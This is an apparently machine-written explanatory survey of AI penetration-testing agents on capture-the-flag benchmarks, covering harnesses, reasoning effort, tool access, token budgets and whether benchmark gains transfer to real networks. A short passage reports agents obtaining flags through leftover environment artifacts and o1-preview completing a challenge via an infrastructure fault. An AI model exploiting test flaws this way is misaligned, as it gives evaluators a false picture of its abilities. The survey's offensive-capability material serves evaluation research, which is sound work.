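# Reasoning, tools and visual input in AI security agents, and which gains carry over to real networks

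## Security tasks, AI agents and what it means for a gain to generalise

An AI security agent is a language model that attempts computer-security work on its own, choosing each command after reading the result of the last. Companies already pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report weaknesses before criminals find them. An agent that could do part of this work would be useful to both defenders and intruders, so AI developers, universities and government institutes measure how good these agents are. Many of their tests use exercises from hacking competitions because a computer can score them.

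Results have changed quickly. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on 40 exercises from professional competitions, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of them. Anthropic reported that a later Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, completed a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax in two of five trials. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so comparing them does not show whether the model or its tools improved, or whether it had more time to work. The comparison also does not show what the same agent would do against a company whose staff were trying to stop it.

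### Capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise with one checkable answer, a secret string called the flag. The challenge's author plants a weakness in a program, file or server and hides the flag behind it. CTF competitions began at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). In the Jeopardy format, each challenge stands alone and nobody interferes with the solver. In the attack-defence format, teams protect their own systems while attacking everyone else's. The standard tests for AI agents use Jeopardy challenges, so the agents face no opponent.

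Organisers usually sort the challenges by the skill they call for:

- Web: find a flaw in a website or the server behind it and use it to reach protected data.
- Cryptography: recover a message or a key from a cipher that someone designed or used badly.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code.
- Binary exploitation, or "pwn": make a running program mishandle its memory so that the solver gains control of it.
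- Forensics: recover hidden or deleted information from files, memory dumps or recorded network traffic. One forensics challenge in the NYU set consists of a file of seemingly random numbers that is really a QR code.

A sixth category, miscellaneous, takes whatever is left over.

One cryptography challenge, called Dynastic, is simple enough to do by hand, and Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, use it as their introductory example. The solver receives an encrypted message and the short Python program that encrypted it. The program moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero. In HELLO, the H moves by nothing, the E by one, the first L by two, the second L by three and the O by four, which gives HFNOS. If A is 0, B is 1 and so on up to 25, and *m* is the original letter at position *i*, then the encrypted letter *c*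 is

*c* = (*m* + *i*) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means that counting past Z starts again at A. The solver reverses the rule with *m* = (*c* − *i*) mod 26.

Most of the work is reading the code correctly. The program leaves spaces and punctuation unchanged but still counts each as a position, so a solver who skips one while counting gets nonsense from that point on.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To attempt Dynastic, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that includes its prompts, tools, memory handling and rules for when to stop. The simplest harnesses offer two tools, one that runs commands and one that submits a flag, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

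In a run on Dynastic, the harness might first send the model an instruction to find the flag and a list of the files provided. The model replies with a command to display those files. The harness runs the command inside a container, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage. The output is the encryption program and the encrypted message, which the harness sends to the model with the instruction in a second call. The model then writes a few lines of code that subtract each letter's position, and the harness runs them. If the result is readable, the model submits it on the third call, and a checker compares it with the stored flag. If the result is gibberish, the model can use it to look for its mistake.

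Zhang and colleagues write the same loop as three repeated operations:

1. Act: from its current memory, the agent produces a response that contains an action.
2. Execute: the environment carries out the action, changes state and returns an observation.
3. Update: the harness adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next round.

The feedback matters a great deal. *InterCode* (2023), an early framework for testing models in such loops, includes a comparison on database queries, which are not security tasks but work the same way. GPT-4 got 9.1% of the queries right with a single try, and 73.7% when it had up to ten turns and could see the result of each attempt. Some of that gain comes from the test's rules, since a run ended as soon as an answer was correct and the model did not have to determine when to stop.

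Models read and write text in tokens, units that are usually a short word or a piece of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in on a single call. The token budget is the total number of tokens an agent may read and write in one attempt. The harness sends the memory again on every call, which uses up the budget quickly. An agent that carries 5,000 tokens of history through ten calls uses 50,000 tokens just reading it.

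Harness designers therefore have to decide what to drop from the agent's context. The agent in Cybench kept only the opening prompt and the last three rounds, so by the fifth round it could no longer see the output of its first command. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues had the model restate its plan and a log of past commands in every response. They also stopped each run after 15 rounds. Dynastic fits easily within these limits, but a challenge that takes an expert several hours may not, and then the score depends on the limits as well as on the model.

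### Three test sets, and what their scores average

Researchers have relied mainly on three public collections of CTF challenges.

| Test set | Challenges | Source | Level | How it grades difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, a practice platform from Carnegie Mellon University | High school | Points; its authors needed 3.5 minutes per task on average |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, New York University's annual competition, 2017–2023 | University | Points from 1 to 500, set by the challenge authors |
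| Cybench | 40 | Four competitions, 2022–2024 | Professional | First solve time, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |

First solve time is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to solve a task. It is based on what people did rather than an organiser's advance guess, and it predicted the results of the 2024 models well. Without hints, none of them solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. It is still a rough measure. The fastest of several thousand teams is not a typical professional, and for some competitions Zhang and colleagues had to count from the start of the event, which includes any time the team spent on other challenges first.

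A success rate on one of these sets is the share of tasks in which the agent found the flag. When researchers run each task more than once, they calculate the share of runs in which the agent found it, then average those shares across tasks.

The first is the mix of tasks. Cryptography makes up 40% of Cybench and 26% of NYU CTF Bench, while binary exploitation makes up 5% of Cybench and almost 20% of NYU CTF Bench. An agent that is good at cryptography and poor at binary exploitation will score better on Cybench for that reason alone. Scores can vary just as much within a category. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lists the original eight models' scores on each task, with partial credit, and their average ranges from 0% on one reverse-engineering challenge to 69% on another.

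The number of tasks also differs between papers that use the same set. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) leaves out ten InterCode-CTF tasks as faulty, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) drops some that were impossible to solve as set up. Percentages from different papers may therefore have different denominators.

Scores also depend on how repeated runs are counted. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench with one attempt per task, and 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave it three attempts and counted the best. Most of the nine entries on Princeton HAL's *Cybench* leaderboard are based on one run each. With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so scores of 20% and 17.5% differ by one task. If the 40 tasks were a random draw from all tasks of their kind, a score of 20% would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

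The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully solved 17.5% of tasks, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10%. When Zhang and colleagues split each task into smaller questions and gave credit for each, o1-preview came out ahead, by 46.8% to 43.9%. The success rate also doesn't account for cost. Princeton HAL lists both GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.5%, but GPT-4.5 cost about $266 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about $17.

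All these figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer systems have surpassed them. The older sets now have the opposite problem of being too easy. When Honarvar and colleagues tested models released between June and December 2025, nearly every model solved every version of three InterCode-CTF challenges, so those challenges no longer distinguish good agents from better ones.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

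Suppose an agent scores 90% on a CTF set. Someone who says this ability "generalises" could be making any of three claims about transfer, which is when success on one kind of task carries over to another.

One claim is that a gain carries over to unseen challenges and real software. The agent that solved Dynastic should also solve a cipher challenge written last week, and perhaps find a flaw in a program that people actually use. Results on fixed public test sets are weak evidence for this, because the challenges and their solutions may be in the model's training data (contamination). Zhang and colleagues note that, in the NYU results, Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 CSAW finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. An obvious possible explanation is that it had memorised solutions from 2022, although the 2023 challenges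 may simply have been harder for it. Honarvar and colleagues test for memorisation with altered versions of known challenges, which look different but can be solved in the same way.

A separate claim is that a gain carries over to networks of many machines. Researchers test this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that can be attacked safely. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a collection of 40 such networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Some are modelled on real incidents such as the Equifax breach, in which attackers exploited a flaw in a web server, found passwords stored in readable form and used them to reach dozens of databases. Unlike in a single CTF challenge, an agent on these networks has to remember what it learned on one machine while it works on another, and decide which of several openings to pursue.

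The hardest claim to support is that a gain carries over to live organisations. These have staff, monitoring and systems that change from day to day, and nobody has set them up so that an attack can succeed.

One of these claims can be true of an agent when another is false. An agent could find new flaws in real software but fail to get through a network of 30 machines. Another might cross a simulated network by using well-known flaws but be useless against a company that keeps its software up to date. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) sorted 81 papers partly by whether they used CTF platforms, simulated labs or live targets. They conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability.

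### From a high score to real-world ability

The step from a high CTF score to the belief that an agent could attack a real organisation depends on four premises:

1. The score reflects skill.
2. The skills combine over many steps.
3. The test targets resemble real ones.
4. Defenders would not change the outcome.

Contamination and shortcuts inflate an agent's score. While building Cybench, Zhang and colleagues found agents getting flags from leftovers in the test environment instead of through the intended weakness, and they closed those gaps. They also cite a broken challenge at OpenAI that o1-preview completed through a fault in the surrounding infrastructure. Scores can also understate skill. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused a task on ethical grounds, and a limit of 15 rounds cuts off runs that might have succeeded. More recently, He and colleagues warn that developers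 now use CTF platforms to train agents as well as to test them, and that a pass-or-fail mark does not distinguish general skill from a close fit to the test.

The second premise follows partly from arithmetic. If an attack needs *n* steps in a row and the agent completes each independently with probability *p*, it completes the whole chain with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 90% per step, ten steps succeed about 35% of the time and twenty steps about 12%. At 99% per step, twenty steps succeed about 82% of the time. An agent with a high score on single tasks may therefore fail at most long attacks, and a small improvement per step can sharply raise its success rate on long ones. Real steps are not independent, so an agent may do better than these figures if it notices a failure and tries again or finds another way in, and worse if it misreads an early result and bases everything afterwards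 on the mistake.

There is serious disagreement about the third premise. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTF challenges can be good proxies for real hacking, and some of theirs use publicly catalogued flaws in real software. But they acknowledge that a challenge typically exercises one skill in isolation. A CTF author guarantees that the target can be broken into, and often gives the solver the server's source files. Real software also comes with protections that an exercise may leave out. Yan describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, on which Claude Mythos produced 157 working exploits with the standard protections switched off and 45, less than a third as many, with them on.

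CTF scores provide no evidence about the fourth premise, because the tests have no defenders. A wrong guess in Dynastic only uses some tokens, but on a company network it may set off an alarm, after which somebody disconnects the machine. Defenders do not always make a difference, though. Anthropic notes that the Equifax attackers used a publicised flaw that the company had not yet patched. The premise seems reasonable for neglected systems and much less so for well-watched ones, and anyone who relies on it should say which kind of system they mean.

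### Why the causes are hard to separate

When a new model beats an old one, the model is rarely the only change. The new model usually reasons more before each action and has better tools and a larger budget, and it often runs in a different harness.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues limited most models to 2,000 tokens per response but allowed o1-preview 32,768. It was the only model they tested that was built to reason at length before answering, and it often returned nothing under the smaller limit. The larger limit was sensible, but it means that comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the limit. o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks in that paper, while Princeton HAL lists it at 20% on the same benchmark. The gap is four challenges and each score comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the difference, and the rest would have to come from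 the set-up.

Test settings also differ between papers. Most models in the original Cybench experiment could use at most 15 rounds of 8,000 tokens, or 120,000 tokens in total, and their first submitted answer ended the attempt. Honarvar and colleagues allowed 200,000 tokens and three submissions. Differences between the two papers' results therefore reflect the extra tokens and guesses as well as any improvement in the models.

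The harness alone can affect results more than any other factor. On the 40 simulated networks that Yan describes, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important target in 3 networks with one harness and in 37 with another. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.5 made no progress on five of nine networks without a custom toolkit. A reader who saw only the better result in either case would misjudge what the model could do by itself.

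Researchers can separate the effects of reasoning and tools by keeping the model, tasks and budget the same and changing one thing at a time, such as switching reasoning on or off or adding one tool. Even then, the separate effects may not add up to the total effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the same extra tools helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o, so a tool's value depends on the model. Reasoning is one of the easier factors to isolate because several developers offer models with a setting that turns it up or down.

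## Extended reasoning before each action

Extended reasoning is text that a model writes to work on a problem before it acts or answers. Some models have an on/off switch for it, and others have effort levels such as low, medium and high. In security tests, switching reasoning on has usually improved results moderately, but increasing it further helps much less reliably.

### How developers train models to reason

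A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. This works best with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way.

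In a simple version, the model makes 16 attempts at one maths problem and gets four right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average score is 0.25. Training subtracts this average from each score, which gives the right attempts +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

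The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Over many problems, training reinforces habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a calculation or starting again after a contradiction. CTF challenges suit this kind of training too, because a program can check the flag.

### What reasoning does inside the agent loop

Suppose an agent is working on Dynastic, the letter-shifting cipher from the previous section. It has run a first decryption script, and the output is readable up to the first space and gibberish after it. Before the next command, its reasoning text can do several jobs:

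- Form a hypothesis: the cipher may count spaces as positions, and the script did not.
- Plan a test: change how the script counts and run it again on the same message.
- Interpret the output: if more of the message is readable but it breaks down at a comma, punctuation probably counts too.
- Drop a failed line: if the change makes no difference, stop adjusting the count and reread the encryption program.

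A model with reasoning switched off can do some of this, because it can still write a sentence or two of explanation with each command. Extended reasoning lets it compare several explanations before it uses up an action.

The amount of reasoning per call is separate from the length of the run. An agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning on each of 100 calls and one that writes 5,000 on each of ten calls both produce 50,000 tokens. The second agent considers each step more carefully but sees only ten results. Under a fixed token budget, more reasoning per call leaves room for fewer calls.

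In practice, the effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of different actions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, found that higher effort changes how agents approach a task as well as how long they deliberate. Raising the effort setting in a test may therefore also change the number and kind of actions the agent takes.

### OpenAI's o1 on Cybench

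Some of the earliest careful evidence on reasoning models in security comes from December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release. The American institute gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages, with one tool call per message. The agents worked in Linux containers with the usual security tools, a Python interpreter and reverse-engineering software for compiled programs.

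| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.8% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 27.5% |

o1 solved every task that any of the other models solved, and three more, all of them in cryptography. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in only one. Cryptography challenges often put everything the solver needs in the files, so it makes sense that a model trained to work through hard problems would gain most there. But three tasks are few, and the standard errors on these scores are about six to eight percentage points.

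The British institute's results were less favourable. It used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and grouped them by the expertise required. On tasks for technical people without security training, o1 solved 79% in at least one of ten attempts, against 90% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks for people with one to three years of security experience, the detailed results give o1 36% and Claude 46%, although the summary gives both 46%. The institutes say the two models performed within the margin of error of each other.

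The tested version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. o1's scores therefore reflect its handling of tools as well as its reasoning. o1-preview, also a reasoning model, did slightly worse per attempt than the older Claude, a non-reasoning model. Other differences between companies' models can hide or exaggerate the effect of reasoning.

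### The same models with reasoning on and off

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids this problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Cybench. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.0 with reasoning off and 17.5 with it on. These scores appear to be percentages of the 40 tasks, which would mean the model solved two tasks without reasoning and seven with it.

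Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, ran a much larger experiment on three test sets:

- XBOW: 104 web challenges, which typically take one to three steps.
- The PentestGPT benchmark: 13 practice machines from the training sites Hack The Box and VulnHub. The agent has to find its own way in and gain full control.
- GOAD: a simulated Windows company network with five hosts, where successful attacks take five to ten linked steps.

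Deng and colleagues compared their own agent system, PentestGPT v2, with four existing ones: PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot. They ran each system with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning on and off, for a total of six model settings. The three sets contained 118 evaluation units, counting GOAD as one. They tested each combination three times, so there were 5 × 118 × 6 × 3 = 10,620 runs, which cost about $2,760.

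Each table cell gives the results with reasoning off for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in that order. The number in brackets is how much switching reasoning on added.

| System | XBOW (% solved) | PentestGPT benchmark (machines of 13) | GOAD (hosts of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 45 (+8), 47 (+7), 41 (+7) | 7 (+1), 6 (+1), 6 (+1) | 1 (+0), 1 (+1), 1 (+0) |
| AutoPT | 43 (+7), 44 (+7), 38 (+7) | 6 (+1), 7 (+1), 5 (+1) | 1 (+0), 0 (+1), 1 (+0) |
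| PentestAgent | 52 (+9), 54 (+6), 46 (+8) | 8 (+1), 7 (+2), 7 (+1) | 1 (+1), 2 (+0), 1 (+0) |
| VulnBot | 48 (+8), 50 (+8), 43 (+8) | 8 (+1), 8 (+1), 6 (+2) | 2 (+0), 1 (+1), 1 (+1) |
| PentestGPT v2 | 76 (+9), 81 (+10), 76 (+3) | 11 (+1), 10 (+2), 10 (+1) | 3 (+1), 3 (+1), 3 (+0) |
| Average gain | 7.5 points | 1.2 machines | 0.5 hosts |

Reasoning helped in all 15 comparisons on XBOW and all 15 on the PentestGPT benchmark. Results varied between trials by two to three points on XBOW and by one machine on the PentestGPT benchmark, so many of the individual gains are about as large as this variation. However, 30 gains with no losses are unlikely to be due to chance. On GOAD, reasoning added a host in seven comparisons and made no difference in eight.

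The choice of system mattered more than reasoning. On XBOW, v2 beat the best older system by 24 to 31 points with the same model and reasoning setting, more than three times the average gain from reasoning. On all three test sets, v2 with reasoning off did better than any older system with reasoning on. But the four older systems were only 8 to 11 points apart on XBOW from best to worst, so a user of one of them would have gained about as much from turning reasoning on as from switching to a better one of the four.

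Deng and colleagues say that reasoning added 6 to 10 points on XBOW in every configuration, but their results show a gain of only 3 points for v2 with Gemini 3 Pro. They also label the scores as three-trial averages in one place and as best-of-three results in another. For v2 with Claude Opus 4.5 and reasoning on, the best trial reached 91% and the average was 89%. The inconsistent labelling affects the exact scores more than the gains from reasoning, because the same rule presumably applied with reasoning on and off.

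### Why PentestGPT v2 did better

Deng and colleagues based v2's design on a study of 200 failed runs by earlier systems. In 42% of them, the agent had a sensible plan but lacked a tool or knowledge, or used a command wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but still failed, for example by forgetting a password it had found or committing too early to one line of attack. Better tools could fix 68% of the failures on XBOW, but 79% of those on GOAD persisted whatever tools the agent had.

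The new system therefore has three main additions: well-documented interfaces to 38 security tools, a planner, and a memory that stores findings outside the model's context. The planner keeps a tree of possible lines of attack and gives each one a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. *H* is the estimated number of remaining steps compared with the other lines, *E* is the strength of the evidence so far, *C* is the share of the context window already in use, and *S* is the success rate on this line. The agent gathers more information if the difficulty is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. In between, the model chooses. If the difficulty is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the planner drops the line. For instance, with *H* and *E* at 0.5, *C* at 0.4 and *S* at 0.2, the difficulty is 0.54 and the model chooses.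 If *H* rises to 0.8, the difficulty becomes 0.63 and the agent goes back to gathering information.

Deng and colleagues started with an agent that could only run commands, then added parts one at a time to see what each contributed. All these runs used GPT-5.2 with reasoning on.

| Configuration | XBOW | PentestGPT benchmark | GOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
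| With planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool interfaces added 14 points on XBOW and nothing on GOAD, which fits the analysis of the failed runs. The bare agent did about as well as the four older systems, so their extra components helped little with a strong reasoning model. Adding the parts in a different order might have changed the measured contribution of each.

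With GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning added at least as much to v2 as to the older systems, even though v2's planner already uses a formula for part of what reasoning text is supposed to do, such as deciding when to give up on an idea. Reasoning added less to v2 only with Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5.2, switching reasoning off in the full system hurt performance about as much as removing the memory. On XBOW, v2 fell to 76% without reasoning and 77% without memory, and either change reduced its other results to 11 machines and three hosts.

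Deng and colleagues ran the older systems with default settings, and the systems' developers might have got better results from them. The size of v2's lead is therefore less certain than the effect of reasoning, which comes from comparing each system with itself.

### What an on/off comparison leaves open

The same study shows why comparing old and new models is weaker evidence. In an earlier round of tests, the original PentestGPT solved 27% of XBOW with GPT-4o and 42% with GPT-5. Reasoning may account for some of the 15-point gain, but the models also differ in training data, knowledge of security tools and ability to follow instructions. The newer model is also more likely to have seen solutions to the test during training. An on/off comparison avoids these differences because both runs use the same trained model.

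It does not rule out memorisation, however, because reasoning can help a model recall what it has seen. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked models short factual questions without letting them look up the answers. GPT-5 answered 20.1% correctly at its minimal setting, where it wrote no reasoning, and 41.4% with low reasoning effort. The 13 machines in the PentestGPT benchmark have public walkthroughs, so some of the gain there could come from better recall.

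PentestGPT v2, using Claude Opus 4.1, also completed 10 of the 13 machines in a live Hack The Box competition in 2025. Solutions were not yet public, so memorisation is unlikely to explain v2's overall ability, but Deng and colleagues did not repeat the on/off comparison in the competition.

Deng and colleagues also did not compare the two settings at equal token use. An agent that skips reasoning could use those tokens for more actions or a second attempt. A model with reasoning switched off has still had reasoning training, which may have improved its shorter replies. The comparison therefore measures what the reasoning text adds during a run and may understate what the training contributed.

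### When more reasoning does not help

Giving a reasoning model more effort is different from adding reasoning where there was none, and *Reveree* is the closest test of extra effort on security tasks. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, all with the same harness. They divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. On hard challenges, agents usually recovered the program's structure but then got stuck on understanding it, for example on working out which conditions a valid input must meet. Neither higher reasoning effort nor larger budgets rescued many of these runs. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models lacked competence, not resources.

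Extra effort can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise have solved. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra high led it to solve five new tasks but fail eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Some variation is normal because agents behave differently from run to run. These were not security tasks, but the result shows how a total score can hide losses.

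Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, deliberately built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant mathematical statements, and has to count the fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. The irrelevant numbers kept appearing in its reasoning text.

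Another task asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor (correlation 0.73), but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely corrected this mistake. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, models often tested too many possibilities and second-guessed correct deductions in their longest answers.

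The puzzle results are the weakest evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell most consistently when the models determined their own reasoning length, and in that case a long answer may be a sign that the model was already confused. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning, the results were mixed. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

None of these tasks involved security, so any comparison with hacking is an inference. The fruit task resembles reading the output of a network scan or a large log file, where most lines are irrelevant and one matters. The grades task resembles choosing which of several machines to attack based on weak clues. The logic puzzles are closest to reverse engineering, where the solver must satisfy many conditions at once. But cryptography also requires long chains of deduction, and o1 made its clearest gains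 there, so a security task that involves deduction will not necessarily suffer from longer reasoning.

### When the missing ingredient is knowledge

Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model hasn't learned and doesn't have in its context. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and found that, once reasoning was on, more of it rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. With more reasoning, some models gave more wrong answers, mostly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. One model gradually turned a tentative guess into a confident claim in its reasoning as it invented details to support the guess.

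Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model contains *I* bits of information about which is right. Then, however long the model reasons,

probability of error ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*.

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ *m* is 10. A model with no information about the answer must be wrong at least 90% of the time, and a model with three bits at least 60%. The length of the reasoning does not appear in the formula. An agent lacks information in this way when it is guessing a randomly generated password or needs the details of a flaw published after its training ended. These security examples are again inferences.

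The limit no longer applies once the model can obtain new information. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged but raised its share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. Security agents can often look things up or run a program to see what it does, so they are usually less restricted than a model answering from memory.

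In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such feedback helps on a task close to finding vulnerabilities. Agents had to produce an input that would make a real program follow a particular path through its code. Seven models using the same harness succeeded 19.3% of the time on average when they had only the source code, and 36.4% when they could also check how close each attempt came. The benefit varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 went from 1.7% to 23.3%, while Qwen3.8-Max went from 50% to 55%, which suggests that Qwen3.8-Max could work out most of its successful inputs from the code alone.

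PlayerTwo, the one machine in the PentestGPT benchmark that PentestGPT v2 never took over, is harder to classify. It uses a custom protocol with no public documentation, so neither the model nor v2's reference library contained the facts about it. Deng and colleagues blame a lack of creative reasoning, but the missing documentation is at least as good an explanation. An agent might have learned how the protocol worked by experimenting for long enough, but v2's planner dropped the approach after three failed attempts.

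## Longer runs, larger token budgets and repeated attempts

An agent can learn by experiment only if its harness allows enough experiments. The tests described so far stopped agents after 15 rounds, 100 messages or 200,000 tokens. Some testers now allow tens of millions of tokens per attempt, and recent models solve noticeably more CTF challenges with these larger budgets. However, each further gain of the same size requires roughly doubling the budget again.

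### Four ways to extend a run

- Larger budget: the harness lets the agent use more tokens or take more turns before it stops the run.
- Context compaction: when the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of the run so far, and the harness replaces the older messages with it.
- Resubmission: a wrong answer no longer ends the run, so the agent can revise it or try something else.
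- Parallel attempts: the harness starts several separate runs at the same task, and the task counts as solved if any of them succeeds.

A larger budget, compaction and resubmission all lengthen a single run, which researchers call serial scaling. Parallel attempts don't share information, so one run can't use a password found in another.

Rereading the history counts towards the token budget, so an agent that carries an average of 100,000 tokens of history per call gets only about 500 calls from a budget of 50 million. Without compaction, a model with a 200,000-token window would have to stop such a run once the history filled the window, or the harness would have to delete old messages.

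Deleting old messages can be costly. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares harnesses that all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to look for vulnerabilities in the same ten tasks. OpenCode succeeded on all ten for $8.58. Cybench and EnIGMA, which both simply cut off old history, each succeeded on five, for $49.34 and $21.06 respectively. Agents that lose their earlier findings may have to repeat the work, although these harnesses differ in other ways too.

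### Why older models gained little

Until recently, a larger token budget raised the cost of a run but did little to improve the results, because older models lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from errors and planned badly over long runs.

In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries jointly tested two models, called E and F, on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Both models reached diminishing returns before one million tokens. Model E often hit its token limit on Cybench, but raising the limit did not raise its success rate.

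The agent made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues also compared the wording of consecutive reasoning steps and found near-repeats in 55.3% of Model E's runs. In one, the agent wrote on two successive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond. Failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28, so most of the budget went to failed runs.

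Separate attempts helped these models more. Over repeated attempts at 79 InterCode-CTF tasks, Model F solved 57% of them in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 49%. Starting over gets an agent out of a loop, which a longer run may not do.

### The AISI and Irregular experiment

In March 2026, the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), published evidence that newer models had partly overcome these problems. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private challenges. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction.

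Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and they rose more for newer models. Overall, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do them.

Individual runs were affordable, but repeating them is expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for one model.

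AISI notes that the experiment covered only security tasks and that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more runs. AISI also could not say how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model. Older and newer models used the same type of harness, which suggests that the ability to benefit from a long run depends on the model. But that comparison does not show how much compaction contributed, which would require runs with and without it.

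### Cumulative success curves

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Its security data, which AISI had already collected, cover 71 CTF tasks with five runs per task and a cap of 50 million tokens.

They plot the results as a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of runs that succeed within a given number of tokens. Suppose an agent makes five runs at one task. One run finds the flag after 3 million tokens, another after 12 million, a third after 40 million, and two never find it. The curve stays at zero until 3 million tokens, when it rises to 20%. It then rises to 40% at 12 million and 60% at 40 million. Averaging over many tasks gives a smoother curve.

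A cumulative success curve can never fall, because each success stays counted, so it cannot show an agent going wrong after it has found the answer. Reading a low-budget score off a long run also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a tighter limit.

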